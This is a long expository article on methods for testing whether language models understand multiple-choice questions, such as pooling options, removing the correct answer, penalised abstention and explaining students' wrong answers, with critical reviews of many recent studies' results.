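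For N questions and a pool of M options, the chance of guessing every answer correctly is (M − N)!/M!. Four questions with four options each make a pool of 16, so the chance is 1/(16 × 15 × 14 × 13), or about 1 in 44,000. If each question keeps its own four options, the chance is 1 in 256.

In September 2026, Eltahir and colleagues reported results for 18 models on eight benchmarks. Every model did worse with the pooled options on every benchmark. The figures below come from 95 groups of four questions in RACE, the collection of English reading exams. The last two columns count a group only if the model answered all four questions correctly.

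| Model | Accuracy, separate questions | Accuracy, pooled | All four right, separate | All four right, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.3% | 92.9% | 86.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.8% | 86.3% | 84.2% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 79.5% | 71.6% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.7% | 74.5% | 62.1% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% | 63.7% | 64.2% | 22.1% |

Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-7B were level on the ordinary exam, which asks each question separately, but 11 points apart after pooling. Pooling makes lucky guesses less likely, but this explains little of the fall in scores, since Qwen2.5-7B still drops from 0.86 to 0.61 after correcting for chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost only 3.4 points, which may be little more than noise, since regrouping the questions at random on another benchmark moved scores by up to 3 points.

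A pool is also a longer list to read, which might cause the drop. To check, Eltahir and colleagues built pools of the same length in which every wrong option was the correct answer to a question about an unrelated text. They did this with QuALITY, a set of questions about long articles. Five open models averaged 76% on the separate questions, 60% with the ordinary pool and 84% with the unrelated options. Twenty options, 15 of them irrelevant, were easier than four plausible ones, so the length of the list did not cause the drop.

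Some of the loss comes from questions with two defensible answers. Three models looked for other options in the pool that would also answer each QuALITY question, and at least two of them named one for 7.5% of the questions. Removing the affected groups raised the share that Gemini 3.6 Flash answered entirely correctly from 52% to 56%. These three models were also among those being tested, and they may have missed ambiguities that a person would notice.

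Eltahir and colleagues use "elimination credit" for the points that a model earned by ruling out wrong options and lost to pooling. That credit is sometimes deserved. A student who rejects "the truck" and "the car" because neither can push harder than the other has used Newton's third law. Pooling shows how much a model depends on having a short list of options, but a weak grasp of the subject is only one possible reason for that dependence.

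A good pooled score also doesn't rule out recall, because the questions and the correct answers keep their wording. On RACE, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 67% of the questions correctly without seeing the passages. All the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the results probably understate what the newest ones can do.

Larger groups make the test harder, partly because the model must get more answers right. When the groups grew from three questions to six, the share that Qwen3-32B answered entirely correctly fell from 35% to 9%, while its accuracy on single questions fell only from 70% to 64%. If its errors were independent, those accuracies would give shares of 0.70³ ≈ 34% and 0.64⁶ ≈ 7%. Most of the fall came from having to get six answers right instead of three.

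The truck question is hard to use in a pool because every question about the size of the forces in a collision has the answer "both the same", and each option can be the correct answer to only one question. A tester would have to combine it with questions that have other answers, such as which vehicle accelerates more and which has more mass. The tester would then have to rewrite the options, since "the car" and "the truck" would answer several questions.

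### Taking answers out of the pool

Pools can also show whether a model notices that the right answer is missing. Eltahir and colleagues removed two of the five correct answers from each QuALITY group and told the models to write "none" where no option fitted. Gemini 3.8 Flash still gave an answer to 17% of the questions whose correct answer had been removed, Gemini 3.6 Flash to 28%, and seven of the eight open models to between 87% and 100%.

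The format strongly affects how often this happens. When the same questions appeared separately with "none of these" listed as an option, the rate ranged from 10% to 56% across all 11 models. Qwen3-32B's rate fell from 99% to 52%, so it could apparently reject many of the options but rarely wrote "none" unless it was listed. Listing the option also made ten of the models more likely to reject every answer to questions that did have a correct one. Replacing the correct answer to a single question with "None of the other answers" has the same problem.

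### Using better-known names as distractors

A model might pick a wrong answer because the name is familiar. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested this on 12,210 factual questions, using Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each answer is. On one question, the correct answer was Marie de' Medici, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose the better-known Marguerite of Valois.

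GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question, and a program chose three of them for each version of the question. For one version, it chose them at random. In the "popular trap" version, all three were better known than the correct answer, and in the reverse version all three were less well known.

Abdallah and colleagues report that when models missed trap questions whose answers they had earlier recalled without help, they chose a better-known name 99.8% of the time. Every distractor in the trap version is better known than the key, so a model that picked at random would produce the same result, and the figure is no evidence of a preference. The same design also produces the strong negative correlation they report between being right and choosing a popular name. Their claim that models choose popular wrong answers 66% of the time comes from a single model on one of the four datasets,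 where it got 69% of the questions wrong.

A fairer test is whether accuracy falls when the distractors become more famous. Across 22 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 42.5% with random distractors, 43.8% in the trap version and 43.3% in the reverse version, so famous names did not lower average accuracy. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names are easy to rule out because they fit the question poorly. But the reverse version is a weak comparison because it used random distractors whenever there were too few obscure ones.

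Stronger models did show an effect on the one dataset where Abdallah and colleagues tested them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.1% with random distractors, 58.7% in the trap version and 67.3% in the reverse version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6% on the same three versions. Newer models have since replaced both. The questions also ask for names rather than requiring the model to use a concept. The nearest equivalent in the truck question would be a distractor with a familiar physics phrase, such as "the one with more momentum".

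### Removing the options altogether

Without options to compare, a model must produce the answer itself. The question may then need new wording. "Which experiences the larger force?" implies that the forces differ, unless "both the same" is an option. "How do the forces on the truck and the car compare?" avoids the problem. A person or a second model also has to mark the answers, and either can make mistakes.

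Abdallah and colleagues found that answer options can hurt a model's performance, even though they include the correct answer. Five open models first answered one of the datasets without options. When given the trap version of the questions they had got right, they chose the correct answer only 52% of the time. The famous names may be responsible, but without the same figure for random distractors, the cause could equally be the presence of a list of options or the need to answer with a letter.

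*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, February 2026) studies theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel, and finds a difference between models with and without reasoning. In one of its tests, HiToM, characters move objects between containers and sometimes lie about it, and the model has to say where one character thinks another thinks an object is. Some questions nest these beliefs four levels deep. The model chooses its answer from a list of containers, 15 of them in one example.

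When Gong and colleagues removed the list of options, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 55% to 69%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 48% to 63% with reasoning on but fell from 56% to 51% with reasoning off. They argue that the reasoning models had been looking for reasons to support one of the options instead of following the story, and they include an example of written reasoning that seems to show this.

Another possible explanation is the length of the answers. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens for every model that supported a limit. DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where such a limit would fall, so some of them may be answers that the model never finished. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, it scored 71% with the options still there, higher than its score without them. Removing the options may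 have helped mainly by shortening the reasoning.

Hiding the options while the model reasoned and showing them afterwards helped on HiToM but not on two tests with more open questions. In one question, the model had to say why a girl smiles at her friend while other children play. It decided that she was suggesting a trip to the park, which none of the options mentioned, and then chose a wrong option. A question like this has many reasonable answers, so the model needs the options to narrow them down. It doesn't need them for the truck question, where the forces are equal whether or not anyone lists that as an option.

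## Removing the correct answer

If only the distractors change, a model that recognises "both the same" as the right answer can keep picking it. To prevent this, the tester replaces the correct answer with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct.

A 3,000 kg truck collides with a 1,000 kg car. Which experiences the larger force?

- (A) the truck
- (B) the car
- (C) None of the other answers
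- (D) it depends on which was faster

The physics is the same, but option C no longer mentions it, so a model can't choose C just by recognizing a familiar answer. It has to reject the other three options, or work out that the forces are equal and see that no option states this.

A model can still get these questions right through some kinds of recall. If it has memorised "the forces are equal", or replies "the same" to any collision, it can choose "none" because that answer is missing, without using Newton's third law. A model that always chose "none" would also get every key-removed question right. A good score is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless the model also answers correctly when the key is present and "none" is a wrong option.

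### How far scores fall

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) tested 16 models on two exams, each in English and Spanish. One was MMLU, which is public and had 13,346 suitable questions. The other was a private set of about 1,000 questions at Spanish university-entrance level. The models had to reply with only a letter.

On average, the models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. On the English MMLU, average accuracy fell from 66% to 30%. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%.

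A model's score on the questions with the correct answer removed is a better guide to how well it reasons than the size of the drop from its original score. DeepSeek-R1-70B had the smallest drop, from 72% to 60%, and Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that it reasons better than its original score suggests. But o3-mini scored higher on both versions. Llama 2 7B had the third-smallest drop on the English MMLU, from 40% to 29%, because its original score was already low.

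Sánchez Salido and colleagues also take the larger loss on the public exam as a sign of contamination. The two exams also differ in subject and difficulty, so a gap of seven points is weak evidence. The researchers add that models lost more on questions in the original language than on translations, which a model is less likely to have seen. But their averages show slightly larger losses on the translations: 58.4% in Spanish against 56.9% in the original English on MMLU, and 50.2% in English against 49.8% in the original Spanish on the private exam.

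The subject made a much bigger difference. On the private exam in English, o3-mini's chance-corrected score stayed at 0.98 in mathematics but fell from 0.65 to 0.05 in literature. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast with 28 models on MMLU, where scores fell by 14.6% in mathematical reasoning and 48.1% in business ethics. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and check whether it is among the options, whereas in literature it has to judge each option, and some may be partly right. Calculating also takes intermediate steps, which o3-mini works through before it answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to give a letter straight away, and its score in mathematics fell from 0.55 to 0.10.

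Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed the correct answer from each of 100 medical exam questions. A clinician confirmed that "none" was now correct for only 68 of them. The researchers asked six models to reason through the questions step by step.

| Model | Correct with the key, of 68 | Correct without the key, of 68 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
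| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 26 |

These counts come from the paper's table. The paper's text gives different drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, and the printed margins of error would fit 74 questions rather than 68. Bedi and colleagues report that even DeepSeek-R1's drop is statistically significant, but a net loss of six questions is weak evidence. If eight answers changed from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, McNemar's statistic would be 3.6, just below the usual significance threshold of 3.84.

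Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, so the drops suggest that the models were matching patterns. That inference fails if some of the questions were faulty, or if the models avoided "none" for reasons unrelated to medicine.

### Questions that break when the key is removed

Many medical questions ask for the best next step or the most likely diagnosis. Several options may be acceptable, and the correct answer is only the best of them. Removing it makes the second-best option correct and "none" wrong. This probably explains many of the clinician's 32 rejections.

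The same can happen in physics. Suppose the question asks why the people in the car fare worse. The key is "the car has the larger acceleration", and one distractor is "the car has less mass". The key is the better explanation, but if the tester removes it, a model that chooses the distractor has given a true and relevant answer.

In *WiCkeD*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) trained a program to find best-answer questions and estimated that they make up about 20% of MMLU. Sánchez Salido and colleagues removed only the questions that already had an option such as "none of the above" or "all of the above", so the best-answer questions stayed in their test. In the worst case, these questions would account for most of o3-mini's 24-point fall, but not for the average fall of 36 points.

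Even in mathematics questions, removing the keyed answer can leave another correct answer among the options. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, checked 1,237 ten-option questions and discarded 119, 47 because the key was doubtful and 72 because another option could pass as correct. One discarded question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. The key was "1:04", but the options also included "15:60", which is correct.

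### Why some models score below chance

Six of the 16 models that Sánchez Salido and colleagues tested scored below 25%, the score expected from random guessing, on the key-removed questions in the English MMLU. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, so it must have been avoiding "none", the correct answer to these questions.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learned to avoid "none of the others" from exams, where it is a common option but seldom the right one. They treat the low scores as evidence that these models rely almost entirely on memorisation. But a habit of avoiding one phrase is weak evidence of whether a model has memorised the answers or understands the subject.

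*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests another explanation. A model that compares the options and picks the best fit will always pick one, even if all of them are wrong. "None" is hard to include in that comparison because it is a statement about the other options. In the paper's tests, when "none" replaced the correct answer, every model except GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose it less than half the time.

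The drop can make a model seem unable to add when it can. In *When All Options Are Wrong* (2024), Góral and Wiśnios gave models additions of up to three digits with two options and no "none of the above" choice. When both options were wrong, a model could pass by saying so or by giving the correct sum. GPT-4o chose correctly 82% of the time when one option was right, but passed only 7% of the time when both were wrong.

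Training models to follow instructions may be part of why they fail this test. The basic version of Qwen-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, passed 98% of the time when both options were wrong. A version trained further to follow instructions and match human preferences passed 5% of the time. The basic version may have written out the sum without considering the options, so its 98% pass rate doesn't prove that it rejected them.

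People also hesitate to object. Góral and Wiśnios gave 50 volunteers a 30-question quiz that included three sums with no correct option. The volunteers got almost all the ordinary sums right, but some didn't object to the faulty ones, even though they could write comments. The paper's counts of how many failed to object are inconsistent. Elhady and colleagues also cite research showing that people taking exams avoided "none of the above" when it was correct.

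Knowledge still affects whether a model chooses "none". In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answers from questions about videos. The models chose "none" more often on questions they had originally answered correctly, but even on those they usually chose a wrong option. A low score can therefore come from both a lack of knowledge and a tendency to avoid "none", so the tester needs a way to measure them separately.

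### Separating reluctance from ignorance

Researchers who test hearing have the same problem. A listener who rarely reports a faint tone may hear badly or may speak up only when certain. To tell which, the researcher also counts how often the listener reports a tone when there isn't one, then uses signal detection theory to combine the two rates.

For language models, the tester needs a second version of each question that keeps the key and replaces a distractor with "none". Both versions of the truck question can have "the truck" as A, "the car" as B and "None of the other answers" as D. In the intact version, C is the key, "both the same". In the key-removed version, C is "it depends on which was faster". Because "none" is D in both versions, a preference for a letter can't cause the difference in results.

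The hit rate is the share of key-removed questions on which the model chooses "none", and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact questions on which it does so. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, and smaller proportions give negative numbers.

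Suppose that two models both choose "none" on 40% of the key-removed questions.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 2% | −0.25 − (−2.05) | 1.80 |
| Y | 40% | 25% | −0.25 − (−0.67) | 0.42 |

Both models would get the same score on a test that used only questions with the correct answer removed. But X almost never chooses "none" when the correct answer is there, so it can usually tell the two versions apart and is just biased against choosing "none", whereas Y chooses "none" nearly as often when the correct answer is there as when it isn't.

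The theory assumes that each question gives the model some amount of evidence that the answer is missing, and that the model chooses "none" when this evidence passes a threshold. A reluctant model has a high threshold. The distance d′ is the difference between the average evidence on the two kinds of question, measured in standard deviations. It doesn't depend on the threshold if the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds. If both models had a neutral threshold, X would choose "none" on 82% of the key-removed questions and 18% of the intact ones, and Y would choose it on 58% and 42%.

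The formula can't be used if a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. A model that never chose "none" on 200 intact questions would then have a false-alarm rate of 0.5/201, or about 0.25%.

Sánchez Salido et al. and Bedi et al. compared the key-removed questions with the originals, but did not replace a distractor with "none". Almost all the psychology questions in the private Spanish exam already had a "none" option, but the paper gives only overall scores for that subject, so neither study provides a false-alarm rate. Eltahir et al. recorded both kinds of error when they removed answers from their pools.

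A tester can also avoid the word "none" by asking the model to cross out wrong options. In a prompt from *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), the model earns a point for each wrong option it eliminates but scores nothing if it eliminates the right one, and it may eliminate all the options or none. When the correct answer is removed from the truck question, a model that understands the third law should cross out all three remaining options. The tester still needs the intact version to check that the model doesn't cross out everything regardless.

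### Replacing a random option

Elhady and colleagues replace a randomly chosen option with "None of the above", so on a four-option question "none" is correct a quarter of the time. They leave best-answer questions unchanged. Each question follows five worked examples, which usually include at least one where "none" is correct.

Across seven benchmarks, 18 open models lost an average of 12.1 percentage points. This is much less than in the other two studies, mainly because most of the questions still listed the correct answer. A model that never chose "none" would lose points only on the questions where the correct answer had been removed. With four options, that is about a quarter of the questions, so a model that scored 71% on the original questions, which was the average, would lose about 18 points (71/4). Reluctance to choose "none" could therefore explain the whole 12-point loss, but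 so could a mixture of reluctance and ignorance. To find out which, a tester can score the questions that still list the correct answer separately from those that don't, and calculate d′.

The size of the loss is again a poor basis for ranking models. Qwen2.5-7B lost 19.7 points, falling from about 75% to 55%, while a related model that DeepSeek had trained to reason lost only 7.3, falling from about 61% to 53%. Elhady and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to better reasoning, but the reasoning model started lower and the two finished almost level.

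Step-by-step reasoning made little difference on MMLU and similar exams, where the average loss was 5.2 points with it and 5.6 without. Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect with videos. When they asked Qwen3-VL to check each option against the video before answering, it chose "none" on 48% of the questions whose correct answer had been removed, up from 17%. The same instruction lowered its accuracy on the original questions from 67% to 64%. The instruction to check every option may matter more than the reasoning, although the two studies also used different models and questions.

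### Penalising wrong choices

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. In October 2026, Kim and Jung reported results for newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They removed the correct answer from the 1,118 mathematics questions that had passed their check, which left nine wrong options. The list had no "none" option, but the model could write "ABSTAIN". They told the model in the prompt that it would get 4 points for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and that it should abstain if no option was correct.

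To rule out ignorance as the cause of errors, Kim and Jung looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three when the correct answer was among the options. With that answer removed, Gemini 3.0 Flash still chose a wrong option in 9.1% of its answers, GPT-5 in 10.2%, GPT-5-mini in 12.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4%. The much weaker GPT-4.1-nano did so in 45.5%. Without the check for faulty questions, the figure for Gemini 3.0 Flash would have been 13.0%, so faulty questions accounted for nearly a third of its apparent failures.

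Raising the penalty from half a point to two points changed these rates by at most 1.5 percentage points in the six models that Kim and Jung tested this way. The wording of the prompt mattered much more. When the prompt gave the scoring rule and allowed the model to abstain, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time if the prompt didn't mention that all the options might be wrong, and 9.1% of the time if it did. That one extra sentence removed most of the model's errors, so it must already have been able to solve most of these questions and reject the options.

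Guessing was sometimes reasonable under this scoring. With 4 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a guess raises the expected score if it has more than a one-in-five chance of being right. A model that treats the missing answer as a possible misprint might guess which option the examiner meant.

GPT-5-mini did this on a question about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. The task was to find how many points a graph needs to guarantee either three points that are all connected to each other or two that are not connected. GPT-5-mini worked out that the answer was 3 and noted that 3 was not among the options. It then recalled that the answer to a better-known version of the problem is 6, concluded that 6 must be the intended answer, and chose it. On another question, it calculated a sum of about 1.582 and chose 1.618 as the closest option.

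The GPT-5 and Gemini models ran with little reasoning, so they might do better at higher settings. The original questions also didn't allow the models to abstain, so it isn't possible to calculate a false-alarm rate or d′, and a model could have had a low error rate because it abstained too readily. Mathematics may also be the easiest case. On 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option in 42.2% of its answers to questions it had reliably solved. However, these questions had fewer options, and Kim and Jung caution against comparing the two sets directly.

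## Asking why someone would choose a wrong answer

A model can reject a wrong option without being able to identify what is wrong with it. To check whether it can, the tester can ask what mistake would lead a person to choose that option. Someone who grasps Newton's third law can usually explain that people who answer "the car" think the heavier body pushes harder, while someone who has only memorised "both the same" may not be able to explain the mistake.

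There are three versions of this test:

- **Naming the mistake.** A student answered B. What does the student believe?
- **Predicting people's choices.** Which wrong answer do most students choose?
- **Answering as the student.** Suppose you believe that the heavier body pushes harder. What is your answer?

Naming the mistake depends most on understanding the concept, since a physicist who has never taught can often work it out from the answer. Predicting people's choices also requires knowledge of students, whose mistakes vary with their age and what they have been taught. Answering as the student means applying a false rule consistently, which goes against a model's training to give correct answers.

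### Scoring an explanation by carrying out the mistake

The truck question is a poor choice for the first task because the beliefs behind its distractors are almost explicit. A question with a numerical answer makes the mistake less obvious. Suppose the 3,000 kg truck hits the 1,000 kg car and the car accelerates at 12 m/s². What is the truck's acceleration?

The force on the car is 1,000 × 12 = 12,000 newtons. The same force acts on the truck, so its acceleration is 12,000/3,000 = 4 m/s². A student who thinks that equal forces cause equal accelerations will answer 12, and one who inverts the mass ratio will answer 36.

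If the tester asks what mistake leads to 36, the model may reply that the student "confused the masses". Nobody could calculate an answer from that explanation, even though it sounds right. The tester should ask for a rule that another person could follow, then follow it to check that it gives 36. "The student multiplied by 3 instead of dividing by 3" does, but "The student ignored the masses" gives 12, so it fails.

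Two mistakes can lead to the same number. A student might answer 3 after dividing the force by the combined mass of the vehicles, or after giving the mass ratio as the answer. A second problem can show which mistake the student made. Suppose an 80 kg adult on ice pushes a 20 kg child, who accelerates at 2 m/s², and the question asks for the adult's acceleration.

| Student's mistake | Truck (m/s²) | Adult (m/s²) |
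|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.5 |
| Takes equal forces to mean equal accelerations | 12 | 2 |
| Inverts the mass ratio | 36 | 8 |
| Divides the force by the combined mass | 3 | 0.4 |
| Gives the mass ratio as the answer | 3 | 4 |
| Thinks the heavier body pushes harder, in proportion to its mass | 1.3 | 0.13 |

Only the last mistake contradicts the third law. Students who answer 12 or 36 may accept that the forces are equal but make a mistake when they convert force into acceleration. A tester who wants to check understanding of the third law should therefore also include 1.3 as a distractor.

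The test also needs a control, which is a wrong answer that no plausible mistake produces, such as 7 for the truck question. The tester tells the model that some of the answers may have no likely explanation, and checks whether it invents one anyway. With enough steps, the numbers in the question can produce almost any answer (3 + 12/3 = 7), so the tester has to judge whether a student would really do the calculation. A model that invents an explanation for 7 may be doing the same for 12 and 36, even when its explanations lead to those numbers. The real distractors have to stay in the test, because a model that always replied "no likely mistake" would pass the control.

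*MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turns 101 documented mistakes in school mathematics into small computer programs. Each program applies its mistake to any suitable problem and produces the answer that a student making that mistake would give. One mistake is to simplify √(a² + b²) to a + b. A student who makes it evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 as 13, and gives 11 as the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north.

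Chen and colleagues gave nine open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, three kinds of task. On average, the models solved 65.7% of the problems correctly. When they had to apply a mistake described in words, they produced the expected wrong answer 32.3% of the time. In the third task, they saw a student's wrong answer to one problem and had to predict the same student's answer to another. They predicted correctly 56.1% of the time when the two problems had the same form, but only 40.5% when the form changed, as from the square root to the walk. Some of the success on similar problems may therefore come from copying a pattern in the numbers.

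The models did worse with a description of a mistake than with an example, perhaps because descriptions are often vague. Chen and colleagues point out that a word such as "cancel" doesn't specify exactly where to apply the mistake. Testers who score a model's explanations by following them will run into the same ambiguity.

The comparison with ordinary problem-solving is less reliable. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 63.8% of these school problems, and the far stronger GPT-OSS-120B solved only 65.0%. Since such different models scored about the same, unclear questions or strict marking may be limiting their scores, and these would also lower the scores on the other two tasks.

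### Identifying the wrong option and the reason

Before a model can explain a wrong answer, it has to recognise that the answer is wrong. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) tested this in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* with two-option questions. They asked models to choose the correct option and, in a separate run, the incorrect one. Knowing which option is correct also tells you which is incorrect, so a consistent model should do equally well at both.

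GPT-3.5 and the Llama 2 and Falcon models were worse at choosing the incorrect option than the correct one on all four sets of questions. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step about social situations, its two choices were consistent on 76% of questions, compared with 95% when it was asked for the correct option twice. Some small models picked the incorrect option less often than chance, so they were probably choosing the correct option out of habit. In many of their failed explanations, the larger models argued that an option was right when the task was to say why it was wrong. These models are long out of date, but the habit can affect any test that asks about wrong answers.

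It may have affected the best-known test of whether models can identify the mistake behind a wrong answer. *MalAlgoQA* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2024) collected 807 mathematics questions and 290 reading questions for American schoolchildren, with a written reason for each of the four options. Each model was given a question, one option and all four reasons, and had to pick the reason that led to that option. In mathematics, GPT-4o picked the right reason for 95.7% of correct answers and 66.1% of wrong ones. GPT-3.5 did so for 86.3% and 14.7%.

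The gap probably overstates how much harder it is to recognise flawed reasoning than sound reasoning. One question asks how many times larger a square's area becomes when its sides grow from 3 inches to 6. The reason for the correct answer calculates both areas and ends by stating that the new one is 4 times the original, so a model can match it to "4" just by reading. The reasons for the wrong answers are as short as "Used the change in the length", which leads to 3 but doesn't include the number.

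GPT-3.5's 14.7% is also well below the 25% expected from guessing, so not knowing the mistakes can't explain it. The step-by-step reasoning prompt told the model to put its answer in a field labelled "Correct Choice", even when the option it had to pick was wrong. A model that solved the mathematics problem and entered the right answer there would fail almost every time. That would fit GPT-3.5's higher score of 35.8% without reasoning. GPT-4o may have had the same problem on the reading questions, where reasoning lowered its score on wrong answers from 82.8% to 68.6%.

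Newer models do much better, at least in programming. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin, October 2026) tested 13 models on 60 questions about what a short Python program prints. The questions covered 30 misconceptions from a public catalogue, with one four-option question and one true/false question for each. Claude Fable 5 wrote the questions, and the researchers revised four after checking them. Each model received a question with the wrong answer that a misconception leads to, and described the misconception in its own words.

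| Model | Correct answers to the questions | Misconception described | Misconception picked from a list of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.7% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 76.7% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 55.0% | 53.3% |

The strongest models still described mistakes less reliably than they answered the questions, but some of the descriptions marked wrong may have been reasonable. A wrong answer can have several causes, and the marking accepted only the misconception that the question was written for. Both models did better with the list, which shows the available explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 differ by only three questions in the second column.

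Some of the questions were also easy to diagnose. One misconception is that Python always evaluates both halves of an "and" condition, when it stops if the first half is false. In Yeltekin's example, the wrong option that matches this misconception is "An IndexError from evaluating lst[0] on an empty list". That option almost states the misconception, because the program could only produce the error by evaluating the second half.

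A model can score well on catalogued mistakes by reciting them, because teachers have written about these misconceptions for decades. It can recite the belief behind the answer "the car" just as it can recite Newton's third law. A tester can make recitation less useful by choosing a mistake that textbooks seldom discuss, such as dividing the force by the combined mass, and by changing the numbers and the setting. If the model can still work out the mistake and predict the student's next answer, it must be doing more than reciting.

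An expert's approval is weaker evidence than a correct prediction, because an explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong. In *What Don't You Understand?*, Parker and Zavala-Cerna (2026) had language models describe the misconceptions of medical students in online courses, and subject experts rated the descriptions as excellent. The models worked from the quiz questions, the students' response patterns and the lecture transcripts. The result therefore shows that models can usefully describe mistakes when they know which wrong answers were common, but it is weak evidence of whether they could have predicted those mistakes.

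Even a good distractor can't show everything a student was thinking. In *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions*, Savage and Rebello (2025) removed the options from three questions about energy and momentum and had 1,131 university students write explanations instead. GPT-4o sorted the incorrect explanations into groups, which did not match the original distractors. On a question about a bullet hitting a wooden block and a steel block, the largest group, 34% of responses, misapplied the difference between elastic and inelastic collisions, an error that none of the distractors represented.

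One student correctly wrote that the steel block would move faster, but thought that momentum is not conserved when the bullet sticks in the wood. On a multiple-choice test, that student would have seemed to understand. A human grader checked a sample of GPT-4o's judgements about whether explanations were correct, and largely agreed with them. The groups are less certain because GPT-4o invented them, and labels such as "Misapplying Momentum Principle" could cover several different beliefs. A tester who asks a model to explain a distractor should therefore accept any mistake that leads to it, including ones the question's author didn't think of.

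### Predicting which wrong answers students choose

A model can name a mistake without knowing how common it is. In *Foundational ASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) published 1.7 million answers that 5,000 American schoolchildren gave to mathematics problems, including which wrong options they chose. In February 2026, they reported how well four open models could predict those choices on 236 multiple-choice questions. The models had to name the wrong options that students chose most and least often. The prompt included the correct answer, so they didn't need to solve the problem.

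| Model | Most common wrong answer | Least common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct | 47.9% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.6% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35.5% | 31.2% |
| Random guessing | 35.8% | 35.8% |

With 236 questions, a model that guesses will usually score within 6 points of chance. Only Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B were clearly better than chance at predicting the most common wrong answer, and no model was clearly better at predicting the least common. Worden and colleagues write in their introduction that models fall 15 points below chance on the least common answer, but only the Thinking model did. Its score may be partly due to formatting, because replies that the scoring program couldn't read counted as wrong.

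The students' answers are also an unreliable standard for some questions. A question could qualify with ten responses, only one of which had to be wrong. If a single student got it wrong, that student's choice counts as the most common wrong answer, and any other distractors tie for the least common. Even a model that understood students perfectly couldn't reliably predict such results.

Individual students were even harder to predict. Worden and colleagues gave the models at least 50 of a student's earlier answers and asked them to predict the next one, again supplying the correct answer. When the student's answer was wrong, the models predicted it 3.7% to 13.5% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B scored lowest because it nearly always predicted that the student would answer correctly.

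These low scores are weak evidence that a model doesn't understand the mathematics. Worden and colleagues cite research on science teachers that treats knowing the subject and knowing students' misconceptions as separate abilities, the second of which helps students learn. The physics teaching assistants mentioned earlier knew the physics but predicted only about half of students' most common mistakes. High scores are also hard to interpret, because a model could have read that a mistake is common without knowing why it is wrong. A tester who wants to measure understanding should give this task less weight than the task of naming the mistake.

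### Whether models make the same mistakes as students

A tester can also compare the model's own errors with students' errors, without mentioning students in the prompt. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) did this in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, using real students' answers to 3,202 four-option questions in six subjects, including physics. They tested Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

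When these models chose a wrong answer, it was the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing randomly among the three wrong answers. Model size made little difference to this rate. The smallest Qwen model got 1,781 questions wrong and chose the students' most common wrong answer in 52% of them, while the largest got only 435 wrong and chose it in 59%.

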